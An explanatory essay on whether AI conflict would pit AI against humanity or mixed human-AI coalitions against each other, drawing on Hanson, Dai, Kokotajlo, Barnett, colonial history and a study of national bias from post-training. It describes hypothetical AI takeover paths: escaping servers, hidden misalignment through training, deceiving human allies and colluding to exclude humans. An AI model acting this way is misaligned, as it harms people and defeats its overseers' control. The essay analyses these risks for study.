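# Would a conflict over AI set AI systems against humans, or mixed coalitions of both against each other?

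## What is the disagreement, and where did it come from?

People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how the sides would form if AI systems took part in a large conflict. Many picture humanity on one side and AI systems on the other. Others expect each side to include both people and AI systems, because rival companies and states build AI systems for rival purposes. The disagreement matters because a common hope is that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check, making ordinary people safer. That hope fails if the competitors can settle their differences in ways that harm humanity.

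An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code or moving money, rather than only answering questions. An instance is one running copy of an AI model, and thousands of instances of the same model can run at once. An AI system's principal is the person, company or state it acts for. An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its principal intended. A multipolar world is one in which several powers, human or AI, have comparable strength and none dominates.

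### From Hanson's law argument to the colonial comparison

Robin Hanson's *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) is an early statement of the hope. Hanson, an economist, had asked his undergraduates what sort of robots they would like in the future, and most wanted weak, short-lived, low-status ones. At a workshop around the same time, about two dozen experts mostly agreed that robots must above all have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing. He argued that a person forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could prosper without much fear of theft or violence, rather than one whose people were stupid and sickly or one chosen from a survey of the inhabitants' values.

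Hanson applied this to two periods. While robots are roughly as capable as people, law-abiding robots make good trading partners, and their private goals hardly matter so long as they get what they want by trading. Once robots far outstrip people, humans are more like retirees choosing a country, who have few skills to sell and mostly need the locals to respect their property. Hanson thought this could go well if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with humans. If the same rules protect everyone's property, a robot that helped to rob humans would weaken its own protection against other robots, so the robots' self-interest could protect people who had no power left. A reader commented under the post that the arrangement might hold if there were many competing AI systems, but would collapse if one gained central power.

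Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, challenged the condition. In a 2008 mailing-list message titled *trade or merge?*, he had compared AI systems with two companies that want to cooperate. The companies can trade, which means haggling, enforcing contracts and missing deals because each side knows things the other does not. Or they can merge, which removes some of those problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff acting in the owners' interests. Dai suspected that merging would suit AI systems much better than it suits companies. Two AI systems might build a successor that pursues a compromise between their goals, then hand over their resources to it.

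He applied this idea to Hanson's argument in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019). If AI systems can merge, or can easily make and keep agreements in some other way, they do not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the same laws that protect humans. Work to carry human legal institutions into the AI era would then probably be futile, at least for Hanson's purpose. Hanson replied under the post that it seemed implausible on its face that AI systems would be vastly better at coordination.

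Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who later founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the colonial comparison in another comment under Dai's post. In a 2022 discussion, *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk*, he quoted the passage as his own from three years earlier. It describes several encounters in which the weaker side underestimates how well the stronger side can cooperate. A tiger seizes a child, and the whole band of hunter-gatherers risk their lives to attack it even though the child is already dead. Hunter-gatherers sack a farming village and later face an army that thousands of farmers spent years assembling. Colonized peoples saw European powers that fought each other constantly yet divided Africa, Asia and South America among themselves more or less peacefully.

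Kokotajlo then imagined a "Hansonian prophet" in a Native American tribe. The prophet advises his people to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power, because the laws that keep the peace among Europeans will protect them too. "He would have been disastrously wrong," Kokotajlo wrote, and he expected something similar between humans and advanced AI systems. He granted that the AI systems would have different designs, goals, users and owners, and might even fight each other, but argued that they would still find a way to cut humans out of any deal they reached, as European powers often did with their native allies.

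### The reply: one population or two?

The reply to Kokotajlo is that his comparison assumes two separate populations. Europeans had their own states, languages and loyalties before they met the people they colonized. AI systems have no such separate history, because human groups build and own them, pay for the computers they run on and give them their tasks. Those groups are often rivals, and if their AI systems came into conflict, each side might include humans from the start.

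An early form of this reply appears in the 2022 discussion of Hanson's *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022). Hanson had called it implausible that all advanced AI systems would naturally merge into one and so defeat the checks that competition provides. Kokotajlo cited the colonial passage again and added that humans had likewise ganged up on horses. A respondent, apparently Hanson himself, granted that AI systems could become powerful and doubted only that they would form a coalition against people. He argued that horses had not built humans, and that humans had not grown up inside a horse society, each serving a particular horse.

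Kokotajlo did not think the difference mattered much, and explained why with a story about Atlantis, an island empire at the technological level of ancient Greece, rich in oil, coal and gold. European explorers discover it in 1500, but coastal cliffs make invasion impossible, so Europeans can land only with permission. Atlantean law lets natives use European tools but forbids them to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. This ban represents the likelihood that people will be unable to keep up with AI systems however hard they try. The Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800 Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy, including research. Kokotajlo found it very hard to believe that the Atlanteans would still be in charge, even though every European had arrived on Atlantean terms, many of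 them as servants.

The story answers one part of the reply well, because it makes it hard to argue that servants who arrive gradually, by invitation, must stay servants. It is less useful on the question of division, because there is only one Atlantis. A closer parallel would have several Atlantean kingdoms at war, each with its own European soldiers and engineers, and would ask the reader whether those Europeans would fight for their employers or side with each other. The Europeans in the story also share a continent of origin, and the Atlanteans' own laws keep the two peoples apart. AI systems from different developers might have a comparable bond, for instance if they were trained in similar ways. Kokotajlo himself wrote that there might never be rival AI factions if all the AI systems were copies of one model or products of much the same training.

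Dai's 2019 post also bears on the reply, and it helps both sides. He noted that a corrigible AI system, meaning one that lets a human shut it down or change how it works, would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI system that is not corrigible in the same way. So as long as rival principals keep the power to shut down their AI systems, those systems are poor candidates for a merger. Dai saw this as bad news, because if the ability to merge is a competitive advantage, a principal who insists on control will fall behind.

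### Barnett's version

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, has taken the idea of mixed sides further and made it depend much less on who owns what. The background is a list of his views on AI risk, posted in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*. He thought it likely that no individual AI system would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. Misaligned AI systems, he thought, would more probably work within society, campaigning for legal rights and then working to acquire property. He compared them to genetically engineered people, who might well become cleverer than everyone else without trying to overthrow the state. Hanson similarly describes AI systems as capable residents under a common law.

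Barnett has also considered what would happen if the peace broke down. He expects AI systems to have conflicts among themselves, as humans do. Looking at society as a whole, he sees no particular reason to expect those conflicts to set AI systems against humans, and thinks it more natural to picture AI systems against other AI systems, with humans split between the sides. The sides could form along lines that nobody would recognize today, and might divide a country or a company. He does not claim that AI systems will join today's human conflicts, with American systems siding with America and Chinese systems with China.

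Barnett and his critics disagree partly because they use the word "misaligned" differently. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein use it for AI systems that pursue goals humans do not desire, and argue that this mismatch puts such systems and humans into strategic competition, much like nations with incompatible aims. This usage treats humanity as a single party with a single set of wishes. Barnett usually means that an AI system does not share the values of some particular agent, so it can be misaligned with one group of people while serving another well. He attributes wars mainly to the failure of the institutions that normally keep the peace, since agents with clashing values can live together under law. One critic agreed with him that misaligned AI systems would probably look for human allies, and that existing human conflicts make a united human front much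 less likely, but worried that the AI systems that had not rebelled might also be misaligned and might not much care which side won.

### Three ways the sides could form

The exchange so far has run together several kinds of conflict, and the evidence for one is often no evidence for another.

In the first kind, an AI bloc, AI systems from different makers act together against humans as a group. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, gave an example that Kokotajlo quoted in 2022. In it, twenty superintelligences, AI systems far more capable than any person, all have different goals, and humanity is a twenty-first party. Yudkowsky thinks the natural outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that agreements between such systems would depend on each party's ability to reason about the others' code, which humans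 cannot do reliably. The superintelligences would not need to share any goal except to benefit from a deal that excludes humans.

In a proxy conflict, human rivals fight each other using tethered AI systems, which still serve and depend on a particular principal. *Can AI Quantity beat AI Quality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a world in which every AI model does exactly what its developer intends, and the developers intend to harm one another. Their AI systems fight as proxies, trying to steal assets from the opposing camps in contests decided partly by chance. Each system is aligned with its developer and behaves as a rogue only towards that developer's enemies. But the AI systems also handle all the diplomacy, continually making and breaking alliances, so their principals have much less control than the word "proxy" suggests.

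Barnett's thesis fits a different arrangement, in which independent AI systems with different goals each find human allies. For example, an AI system might escape from OpenAI's servers and join forces with North Korea against other AI systems and their human allies. Both this arrangement and the proxy conflict produce mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems. A proxy coalition lasts while the principal can control its AI systems, whereas independent partners stay together while each has something the other needs. An AI system that no longer needed its human allies could leave them.

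A conflict could also change from one form to another. AI systems might escape their principals' control partway through a war, keep their human allies for a time, and then reach an agreement with the AI systems on the other side.

### Who fights and who gains

Who fights on each side is a separate question from who gains. Human wars have sometimes benefited some animals, but people still decided what happened to the land afterwards. In a proxy conflict, the winning principals may do very well while most people on both sides end up poorer. Humans could also lose a great deal without any fighting, if AI systems came to own nearly everything through lawful trade. Whether that counts as a defeat depends on the measure. Hanson thought his retirees could live comfortably with a small share of a vast economy and no say in running it.

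Kokotajlo's position makes sense only if the two questions are kept separate. It does not require humans and AI systems to line up against each other. In the 2022 discussion he expected a period in which each AI faction has its own human "patsies", whose support it wins with persuasive lies. Later the factions settle their conflict, one way or another, and get rid of the humans. He reasoned that AI systems would keep gaining power relative to people, so human allies would at some point become more of a burden than a help. His original comment already included native allies who fought alongside European powers that later cut them out. Showing that the sides would be mixed therefore corrects the picture of two populations at war, but does not refute his prediction about the settlement. To refute that, critics would have to show that the human members of a mixed coalition would keep enough bargaining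 power to be worth including in the peace.

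## Were the colonial wars fought between two separate populations?

The reply to Kokotajlo treats Europeans and the peoples they colonized as two separate populations, which describes the settlements after the colonial wars much better than the armies that fought them. Europeans were rarely numerous enough to conquer on their own. In *Myths of military revolution*, J. C. Sharman, a scholar of international relations, argues that before the Industrial Revolution Europeans expanded because they could win local allies, and especially because they deferred to powerful states outside Europe. He rejects the common view that constant warfare at home had given them better guns and tactics than everyone else. According to the New York Journal of Books' review of his book on the subject, *Empires of the Weak*, Europeans sent small bands of adventurers and private companies overseas, and these depended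 on local partners.

### The siege of Tenochtitlan

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men. The Mexica, or Aztecs, ruled several million subjects from Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which relies on Wikipedia for its summary, reports that by the final assault in May 1521 Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Even the lower figure means about eighty native warriors for every Spaniard. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall attacks the legend that a few hundred Spaniards toppled an empire. Publishers Weekly's review of the book describes the war he reconstructs as "in many respects a civil war between natives".

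The most important allies were the Tlaxcalans, whose confederation of four small states lay close to the center of the Mexica empire but had never joined it. They had good reason to want the Mexica gone, because a Mexica blockade in a war two years earlier had cut off their salt and starved many of them. Ocon, in *La República de Los Indios*, describes a divided council that decided to offer the Spaniards friendship but attack them anyway. If the attack failed, the council could blame other native groups and accept an alliance. The attack failed after about two weeks of fighting, and the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés. Smith (2019), in *Privilege Campaigning in Tlaxcala*, argues that they soon used the alliance to bring about a massacre at Cholula, a city they hated almost as much as Tenochtitlan.

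It is uncertain what Cortés promised the Tlaxcalans, because nobody wrote it down at the time. The Tlaxcalans later maintained that he had offered to exempt them from tribute and give them several towns. But in the letter to his king that Fitch (2004) reproduces, Cortés wrote that a Tlaxcalan general and about fifty leading men had asked him to admit them to royal service and pardon their past errors. David Carballo, in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), suggests how the two sides could have misunderstood each other. Mesoamerican powers usually taxed the cities they defeated and left local politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain was starting to impose.

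For a generation the bargain looked tolerable. The king pledged autonomy to Tlaxcala in 1535. Charles Gibson's *Significación de la historia tlaxcalteca en el siglo XVI* (1954) describes a vigorous native council around 1550, when few Spaniards lived in the province. The council lobbied hard. Its minutes, recounted in Marshall's *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, record that in 1552 it discussed sending a delegation to the emperor and commissioned a painting of the conquest for him. The Tlaxcalans seem to have left the battles of 1519 out of their history, and Gibson credits this edited version with winning them their privileges.

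Those privileges were worth less than they looked. Smith reports that the crown granted an exemption from tribute in 1585, but according to Gibson the exemption never took effect, and Tlaxcalans had been paying tribute since 1521. They also had to supply labor to build Puebla's cathedral, despite a royal order excusing them from work outside their province. By the end of the century epidemics had killed many of them, and Spaniards and people of mixed descent were moving in. The newcomers' cattle damaged the crops. The council could not pay the tribute it owed, its officials went to jail, and native government stopped for many months.

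Some Tlaxcalans did well for much longer. Marshall describes the Salazars, a noble family who used their ancestry to secure university degrees and church careers many generations after the conquest. Tlaxcalan settlers founded the town of San Esteban on the northern frontier in 1591, and it stayed separate from its Spanish neighbor until 1834. But fighting on the winning side did not reliably bring prosperity. Ocon notes that the Spaniards crushed other native allies, while some of the defeated Mexica became prominent in the colonial nobility.

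### Indian armies and European rivals

Britain and France fought each other in eighteenth-century India partly by backing rival Indian rulers. In the southern state of Arcot, the British East India Company, a trading company with its own army, supported Muhammad Ali Khan Wallajah's claim to rule, and the French supported Chanda Sahib's. At the battle of Plassey in Bengal in 1757, the Company's Robert Clive led about 3,000 men, roughly two-thirds of them Indian. The nawab, or governor, of Bengal opposed him with a much larger Indian army that included a few French gunners. Clive had promised the position of nawab to Mir Jafar, one of the nawab's own commanders, who kept his troops out of the fight.

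The Company relied even more on Indian soldiers, called sepoys, as it expanded. *The Company's Sword* (Welsch, 2022) explains that the Company competed with the British Army for recruits and that Parliament restricted its recruiting at home, so it hired elsewhere. By 1805 it had more than 150,000 troops, the vast majority of them sepoys. White commissioned officers made up only 1 or 2 percent of its forces.

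The two groups remained separate even when they served together. The Company sorted its troops into "European" and "native" forces, and Welsch describes its army as one of the first places where the colonial state made racial segregation a formal rule. An Indian officer could still rise far. Muhammad Yusuf Khan, who had served the Company, tried to make himself ruler of Madurai in the 1760s, but the Company helped defeat him and the nawab of Arcot hanged him. Sepoys in northern India began the rebellion of 1857, and the British suppressed it with the help of other Indian troops.

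The Company's royal allies had mixed fortunes. Mir Jafar got his throne in 1757, but the Company removed him in 1760, then restored him when his successor proved too independent. In 1765 the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and later nawabs became pensioners. Muhammad Ali did much better. Britain and France recognized him in their peace treaty of 1763, and he used the alliance with the Company to strengthen his claims to sovereignty until his death in 1795. In 1801 the Company took over the government of his state and left his family a title and a pension. The rulers of Hyderabad, also allies of the Company, gave up control of their foreign relations around 1800 but kept their throne until 1948.

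### Playing France against Britain

The peoples of the Great Lakes and the Ohio country, the land south of Lake Erie, tried what Kokotajlo's imaginary prophet recommended. For decades they relied on a balance of power between Europeans. Richard White's 1991 history *The Middle Ground* describes a region where neither the French nor their native neighbors could get what they wanted by force. French governors therefore mediated native disputes and gave gifts, including guns and gunpowder. They had to be generous because their allies could turn to British traders instead.

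War between Britain and France broke out in the Ohio country in 1754. The next summer, a force of about 900, more than two-thirds of them native warriors fighting beside the French, destroyed a larger British column under General Edward Braddock near what is now Pittsburgh. Britain then sought the support of the Ohio peoples. At Easton, Pennsylvania, in October 1758, colonial negotiators gave up a disputed land purchase and promised to keep settlers east of the Allegheny Mountains. The Delawares and Shawnees stopped supporting the French. A month later the French blew up their main fort in the region, and the British built a bigger one on the site.

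In the peace of 1763, France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi without consulting the people who lived there. General Jeffery Amherst, the British commander, had already cut back gifts to Native nations and restricted gunpowder, since he saw no need to buy the friendship of people who had nobody else to turn to. Warriors from many nations captured eight British forts that year but failed to take Detroit or Fort Pitt. They still won concessions from the British, who resumed giving gifts and barred settlement west of the Appalachians by royal proclamation.

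Settlers ignored the ban. After American independence, the rivalry between Britain and the United States gave the region's native peoples a second chance to play one power against another, with much the same result. Britain signed the land over to the United States in 1783, again without consulting the native peoples. In 1794 British soldiers shut the gates of Fort Miamis to native allies who were fleeing an American army. A year later native leaders ceded most of Ohio. White's account shows that this strategy could work for a long time, but only while each power needed local help and had a rival nearby.

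### The Berlin Conference

The division of Africa was one of Kokotajlo's original examples. Delegates from fourteen governments, nearly all of them European, met in Berlin from November 1884 to February 1885 to set rules for trade and new claims in Africa. No African ruler took part. The delegates agreed on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger. They also agreed that a power taking new territory on the coast should notify the others and establish some real authority there. John Kasson, an American delegate, proposed requiring the voluntary consent of the inhabitants, but the conference did not make this a rule.

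Pairs of governments, not the delegates in Berlin, drew most of Africa's colonial borders, in separate agreements over the following years. African rulers had signed hundreds of treaties with European agents, often in languages they could not read, and Europeans used the documents mainly as evidence against one another's claims. The delegates also pledged to look after the welfare of African peoples. By 1914 only Ethiopia and Liberia were still independent.

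The colonial powers did not trust each other much. Britain and France nearly went to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a post on the upper Nile. When a general war came in 1914, African soldiers fought on both sides in East Africa. The winners then divided Germany's colonies among themselves.

### Why mixed armies did not protect the allies

Each side in a colonial war, then, normally included both Europeans and local people. Kokotajlo's comparison still holds, because it concerns who gained in the end. He had already applied the point about mixed sides to AI in his 2020 essay. He suggested that one could picture humans with AI advisers defeating other humans, rather than humans fighting robots, and the advisers somehow ending up as the real rulers.

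Some Europeans who lost fared better than local people who had helped the winners, which suggests how much population mattered. French Canadians were on the losing side in 1763. The peace treaty promised them freedom to practice Catholicism, within the limits of British law, and gave those who wanted to go eighteen months to sell their property and leave. The Delawares and Shawnees had helped Britain by deserting France, but within a few years settlers were taking the land that British negotiators had promised to protect. France also lost most of its power in India, but France itself was not colonized. If the same pattern held for AI, the AI systems on the losing side of a war would fare better than the humans on the winning side.

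The pattern has exceptions, many of which depended on rank. Noble families in Mexico often kept land and titles while commoners paid tribute, and Indian princes kept their palaces long after losing control of their armies. Geography also helped Siam, now Thailand, which lost outlying territory but kept its independence, partly because Britain and France preferred a buffer between their colonies.

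Outcomes also varied with how many Europeans settled and how many local people died. The Asian Review of Books, reviewing *Empires of the Weak*, points out that independence in the Americas generally meant political rights for local whites, whereas Indians regained control of India. Disease explains part of the difference. Critics, including Barnett, pressed Kokotajlo on the role of disease in the conquistadors' victories, and he added a caveat to his essay, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. The case for disease is stronger as an explanation of what happened after the conquest. The Tlaxcalans had chosen the winning side, but they died in the same epidemics as their neighbors and had fewer people left to hold their land.

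### Conquerors who fought each other

Kokotajlo also uses these wars to argue that conquerors need surprisingly little unity. Cortés had invaded Mexico without permission. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and recruited the survivors. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, and the Spaniards in Peru were soon fighting each other in a civil war. Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, fought against Portuguese defectors, took Malacca against a rival's orders and eventually lost his position to enemies at home. Kokotajlo concludes that AI systems could likewise take over the world while competing fiercely with each other.

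In a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he explained how such small and quarrelsome forces could win. He described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies who help to win the next battle. During the discussion he put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 percent. A respondent objected to treating native peoples as a single group, since they were rivals who sought allies against each other. These existing divisions help to explain why the method worked, since Cortés did not have to create them.

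The Spaniards were divided too, and Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler conquered them by setting them against each other. Some did try to use the divisions. Manco Inca, who led a rebellion against the Spaniards in Peru, later sheltered several fugitives from the losing side of their civil war. The fugitives murdered him in the 1540s, apparently hoping to earn a pardon and return to Spanish society.

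Something similar happened in India in 1809, when more than 90 percent of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied against their governor. According to Welsch, they seized forts and fought a pitched battle against royal cavalry and horsemen from the Indian state of Mysore. The governor appealed directly to the sepoys to desert their officers. John Malcolm, himself an officer, warned that this endangered the whole empire, because British rule depended on the sepoys' obedience to Europeans. The governor's superiors recalled him, and the officers ended up with more influence than before. The revolt split the Europeans, but its outcome strengthened the rule that Indians must not decide disputes between Europeans.

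Kokotajlo's examples come from places where Europeans succeeded. Albuquerque took ports but left the great Asian empires standing, and Sharman's work is largely about how much Europeans had to defer to such empires. Divided Europeans could defeat some opponents but probably not others. Kokotajlo's own answer to his question is partly that the conquistadors were more cunning, but mostly that they were "united in the ways that mattered". He does not say what those ways were, but the obvious candidates are the features that kept the two populations separate.

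### What kept the populations apart

The conquerors had a homeland that their opponents could not reach. No army from Mexico could threaten Seville, and a Spaniard who failed in the Americas could go home. AI systems have no equivalent, because they run on computers that human companies own, in countries whose governments could cut off the electricity. A system that ran copies of itself on machines outside its owner's control would have a partial refuge, but it would still need someone's power supply. The comparison is weak on this point, at least as long as owners can use the control that ownership gives them.

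The colonial analogy fits better for supplies and reinforcements. Kokotajlo stresses that the conquistadors he discusses won with little help from home, but Spanish control in the following decades rested on continued immigration. Gibson attributes Tlaxcala's decline partly to the changing numbers of natives and newcomers. Instances of an AI model can multiply much faster than ships could bring settlers, and a developer can replace them with more capable successors. For now, though, every new instance needs chips that human companies make and sell, which gives humans a kind of control that the Tlaxcalans did not have over Spanish immigration.

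AI systems are closer to people than the Spaniards were to native Mexicans in language and customs, but much further from them in physical needs. Because AI systems learn from human writing, they start out knowing human languages and a great deal about human customs, whereas Cortés needed an interpreter, a native woman called Malintzin, to talk to his allies. But Spaniards and native people had children together, whose descendants blurred the line between the two populations, and nothing like that happens between people and AI systems. An epidemic that killed millions of people would also not infect AI systems. In Mexico, a difference in immunity shifted land and power to the newcomers without anyone planning it, and a difference in physical needs might shift them to AI systems in the same way.

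Law separates humans from AI systems even more sharply than it separated colonial subjects, but it now favors the existing population instead of the newcomers. The Spanish crown gave native communities their own jurisdiction, under rules that Spaniards wrote. Today humans write the rules, and AI systems cannot own property or bring a lawsuit. This legal boundary protects humans as long as they can enforce it. It also gives AI systems a common interest, because the same rules exclude all of them, whichever company built them. Hanson's proposal to put humans and robots under one law would remove that shared grievance.

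Institutions may have mattered most. Cortés had rebelled against a governor and fought Spanish troops, but he could still appeal to the king, who made him governor of New Spain in 1522. European states had ambassadors, treaties and conferences through which enemies could make peace and divide what they had taken. The Tlaxcalans could petition the king of Spain but could not take their case to the king of France. AI systems have no courts or diplomats of their own, and today they make deals through human companies, contracts and banks. If systems from rival developers learned to bargain with each other in ways their principals could not follow, they could settle matters among themselves as European governments did at the Berlin Conference, even without a homeland.

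## Would AI systems stay tied to rival human principals?

The expectation that a conflict would produce mixed coalitions of humans and AI systems rests on the powers that rival owners have over their systems. Owners control the machines, direct the training, collect what the systems earn and can switch them off. Each of these powers can fail in its own way, and the expectation weakens if they do.

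### Chips, electricity and weights

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. They fit in a file, but running a large model requires loading that file onto many specialized chips and supplying them with electricity, so whoever controls the data center can stop every instance inside it. Governments also use control over computing hardware against each other. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The restrictions covered chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

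Model weights, unlike chips, are easy to copy, and a thief who stole the file would have the whole model. Some developers publish their weights and cannot recall the copies or switch them off afterward. Rivals can also imitate a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, warns that adversaries could do this to the publicly released models that the Pentagon relies on, without breaking into any of its systems.

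A stolen copy of a model runs on the thief's machines and a downloaded copy runs on the user's, so the copy is tied to them instead of to its maker. Two opposing armies could therefore use copies of the same model. This matters because Kokotajlo doubted that rival AI factions would form if every system were a copy of one model.

An AI instance that escaped and ran on other people's machines without permission would have no principal. It might break into computers, rent them with stolen money, or work for someone willing to provide them. A small model can run on a single gaming graphics card, but the largest models need equipment that is much harder to hide.

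Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has described advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". In *All Watched Over* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, asks whether the company that owns the data center or the AI itself would rule this country. He worries that if AI systems are more intelligent than people, people may find it hard to resist giving them more control to gain an economic or military advantage. The company would then have handed over power voluntarily, even though it still owned the data center.

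### Training towards the maker's wishes

Owners influence what an AI system tries to do by training it. In pre-training, developers train a model to predict vast quantities of text. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and keep to a certain character, largely by rewarding answers that people or other models rate highly. A developer could use post-training to favor its own interests or its government's.

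Raters can judge only what a system does, so a system can become misaligned without anybody noticing. A system that shares its maker's aims and one that has only learned which answers score well might behave identically throughout training and differ only when they meet an opportunity that training did not include.

A misaligned system might want more computing time, or a high score on some measure that its developers once used, and have no sympathy for other AI systems or its owner's enemies. It could serve its side in a war for years because that side supplied what it wanted. Its loyalty would last only as long as its side kept doing so, and its owner might think the loyalty was more durable than it was.

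### Money, law and the off switch

AI systems cannot own property or sign contracts in their own names, so whatever they earn belongs to someone else, and a rival cannot lawfully hire one away from its owner by offering it a better wage. This puts AI systems in a weaker position than the Europeans in Kokotajlo's story of Atlantis, some of whom arrived as entrepreneurs.

An AI system could get around this by paying a person to hold money and sign documents for it. The law could also change. Barnett expects misaligned AI systems to campaign for legal rights. If they succeeded, a system with its own income could buy computing time from anyone willing to sell it. It might then choose its clients as a contractor does, instead of being used as a company's equipment, and some of those clients could be at war with each other.

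The power to retrain a system or shut it down looks like the strongest tie, since it does not depend on what the system wants. But it only helps if the owner notices that something is wrong and can tolerate the consequences of using it. Suppose an owner begins to suspect that its air-defense network, which shoots down thousands of drones a night, protects the data centers it runs on ahead of cities. Switching the network off for a week to investigate would leave both exposed, so the owner keeps it running despite the suspicion.

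Owners could also lose control by delegating decisions that people make too slowly. An army might start by requiring an officer to approve every strike. If the enemy's systems react in seconds, an officer who takes a minute to decide is too slow. The army might then let officers approve strikes in batches, later have them approve only the rules for choosing targets, and eventually have them just set general goals. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* accepts that machines can out-fly and out-shoot people, but argues that deterrence still depends on a human ability to imagine what comes next. That is a reason to keep people in charge of strategy for as long as they are better at it, but an army that believed its AI system had become the better strategist would be under the same pressure to delegate strategy too.

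### Do models take their makers' side?

If training ties AI systems to their makers, the systems' answers to political questions should show some trace of it. *Echoes of Power* (2025) compared an American chatbot, ChatGPT, with a Chinese one, DeepSeek, on sensitive geopolitical topics and found both similarities and differences in their answers. Comparing two products cannot separate the effect of nationality from other differences between the companies. The same model may also answer differently depending on who is asking. *We're Cooked!* (2026), a study of political bias in AI translations of recipes, cites work by Walker and Timoneda, who found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT gave more conservative output in the languages of more conservative societies.

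The most useful test is in *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026), which took models from seven developers and compared each one before and after post-training. Three of the developers were Western (Mistral in France, and Meta and Google in the United States) and four were Chinese (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that has strayed over its border, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The researchers ran the accounts with every pairing of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked which country had acted less justifiably, so that a tendency to pick the first country named would not look like a preference for that country. The main results use the 31 of 79 scenarios in which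 the answers were consistent.

The bias scores are in log-odds, where 0 is neutral, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favor and +3 means about 20 to 1. Before post-training, most of the models were close to neutral about China. During post-training, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from −0.15 to +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favor. All three Western models moved against China, by between 0.72 and 2.04, and two of the other Chinese models moved towards it. The exception was 01.AI's Yi, which moved slightly against China.

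So six of the seven models shifted toward their maker's country or region. With so few models, a split at least that lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. A test that also accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support (p = 0.032). Still, only Qwen ended up clearly favoring China.

Some results fit poorly with the idea that models side with their home countries. The Western models disfavored China most when its opponent was Indonesia, Canada or Australia, and least when its opponent was the United States. Mistral's model disfavored France in English and slightly favored it in French, although the English result is shaky because the model rarely gave either of the permitted answers. Qwen's bias also shrank when it could write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. Its final choices then split almost evenly, though the underlying probabilities still leaned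 towards China.

The bias also appeared when Bladon and Bent repeated the test with invented countries, so it did not come only from remembered facts about China. Qwen gave its highest rating to a country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, and its lowest to "Bretherland", which Mistral's model rated highest.

The models in the study were small, and the largest commercial systems might behave differently. The scenarios also left out Taiwan, Hong Kong and other subjects on which Chinese developers probably have the firmest preferences. The researchers could not tell whether any developer had produced a national bias deliberately or as a side effect of other training.

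Even if the pattern holds for larger models, it would not show allegiance. A model that judges China's actions reasonable in an imaginary border dispute might still help China's enemies, and Bladon and Bent did not test whether it would. Their main finding could even count against lasting loyalties, because if a model picks up its national leanings in post-training, anyone who steals or downloads the weights can post-train it again. An army could change a captured model's outlook much more easily than the East India Company could have changed a captured French officer's.

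### Rival armies

The governments that are buying AI systems provide better evidence that these systems will divide along human lines. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, recounts that the US defense secretary signed a memo on January 9, 2026, ordering the armed forces to become "AI-first". She objects that the memo treats an AI arms race as a settled fact instead of arguing for one. The passage she quotes also requires military systems to allow the rapid replacement of components, which would help keep AI systems tied to the armed forces because a system that its owner can easily replace has little bargaining power.

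In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A memo of November 30 sets October 1, 2027 as the date for the command to begin operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon intends to choose a commander by early January and to consult Congress, whose authorization a new command needs. If Congress does not act, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

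Many of these machines are not AI agents in a strict sense. An uncrewed aircraft may have a human pilot at a desk, and a drone can follow a target by itself without having goals that could conflict with its owner's. But the command's purpose is to make such machines cheap and numerous, and as their numbers grow, it becomes less practical for a person to supervise each one.

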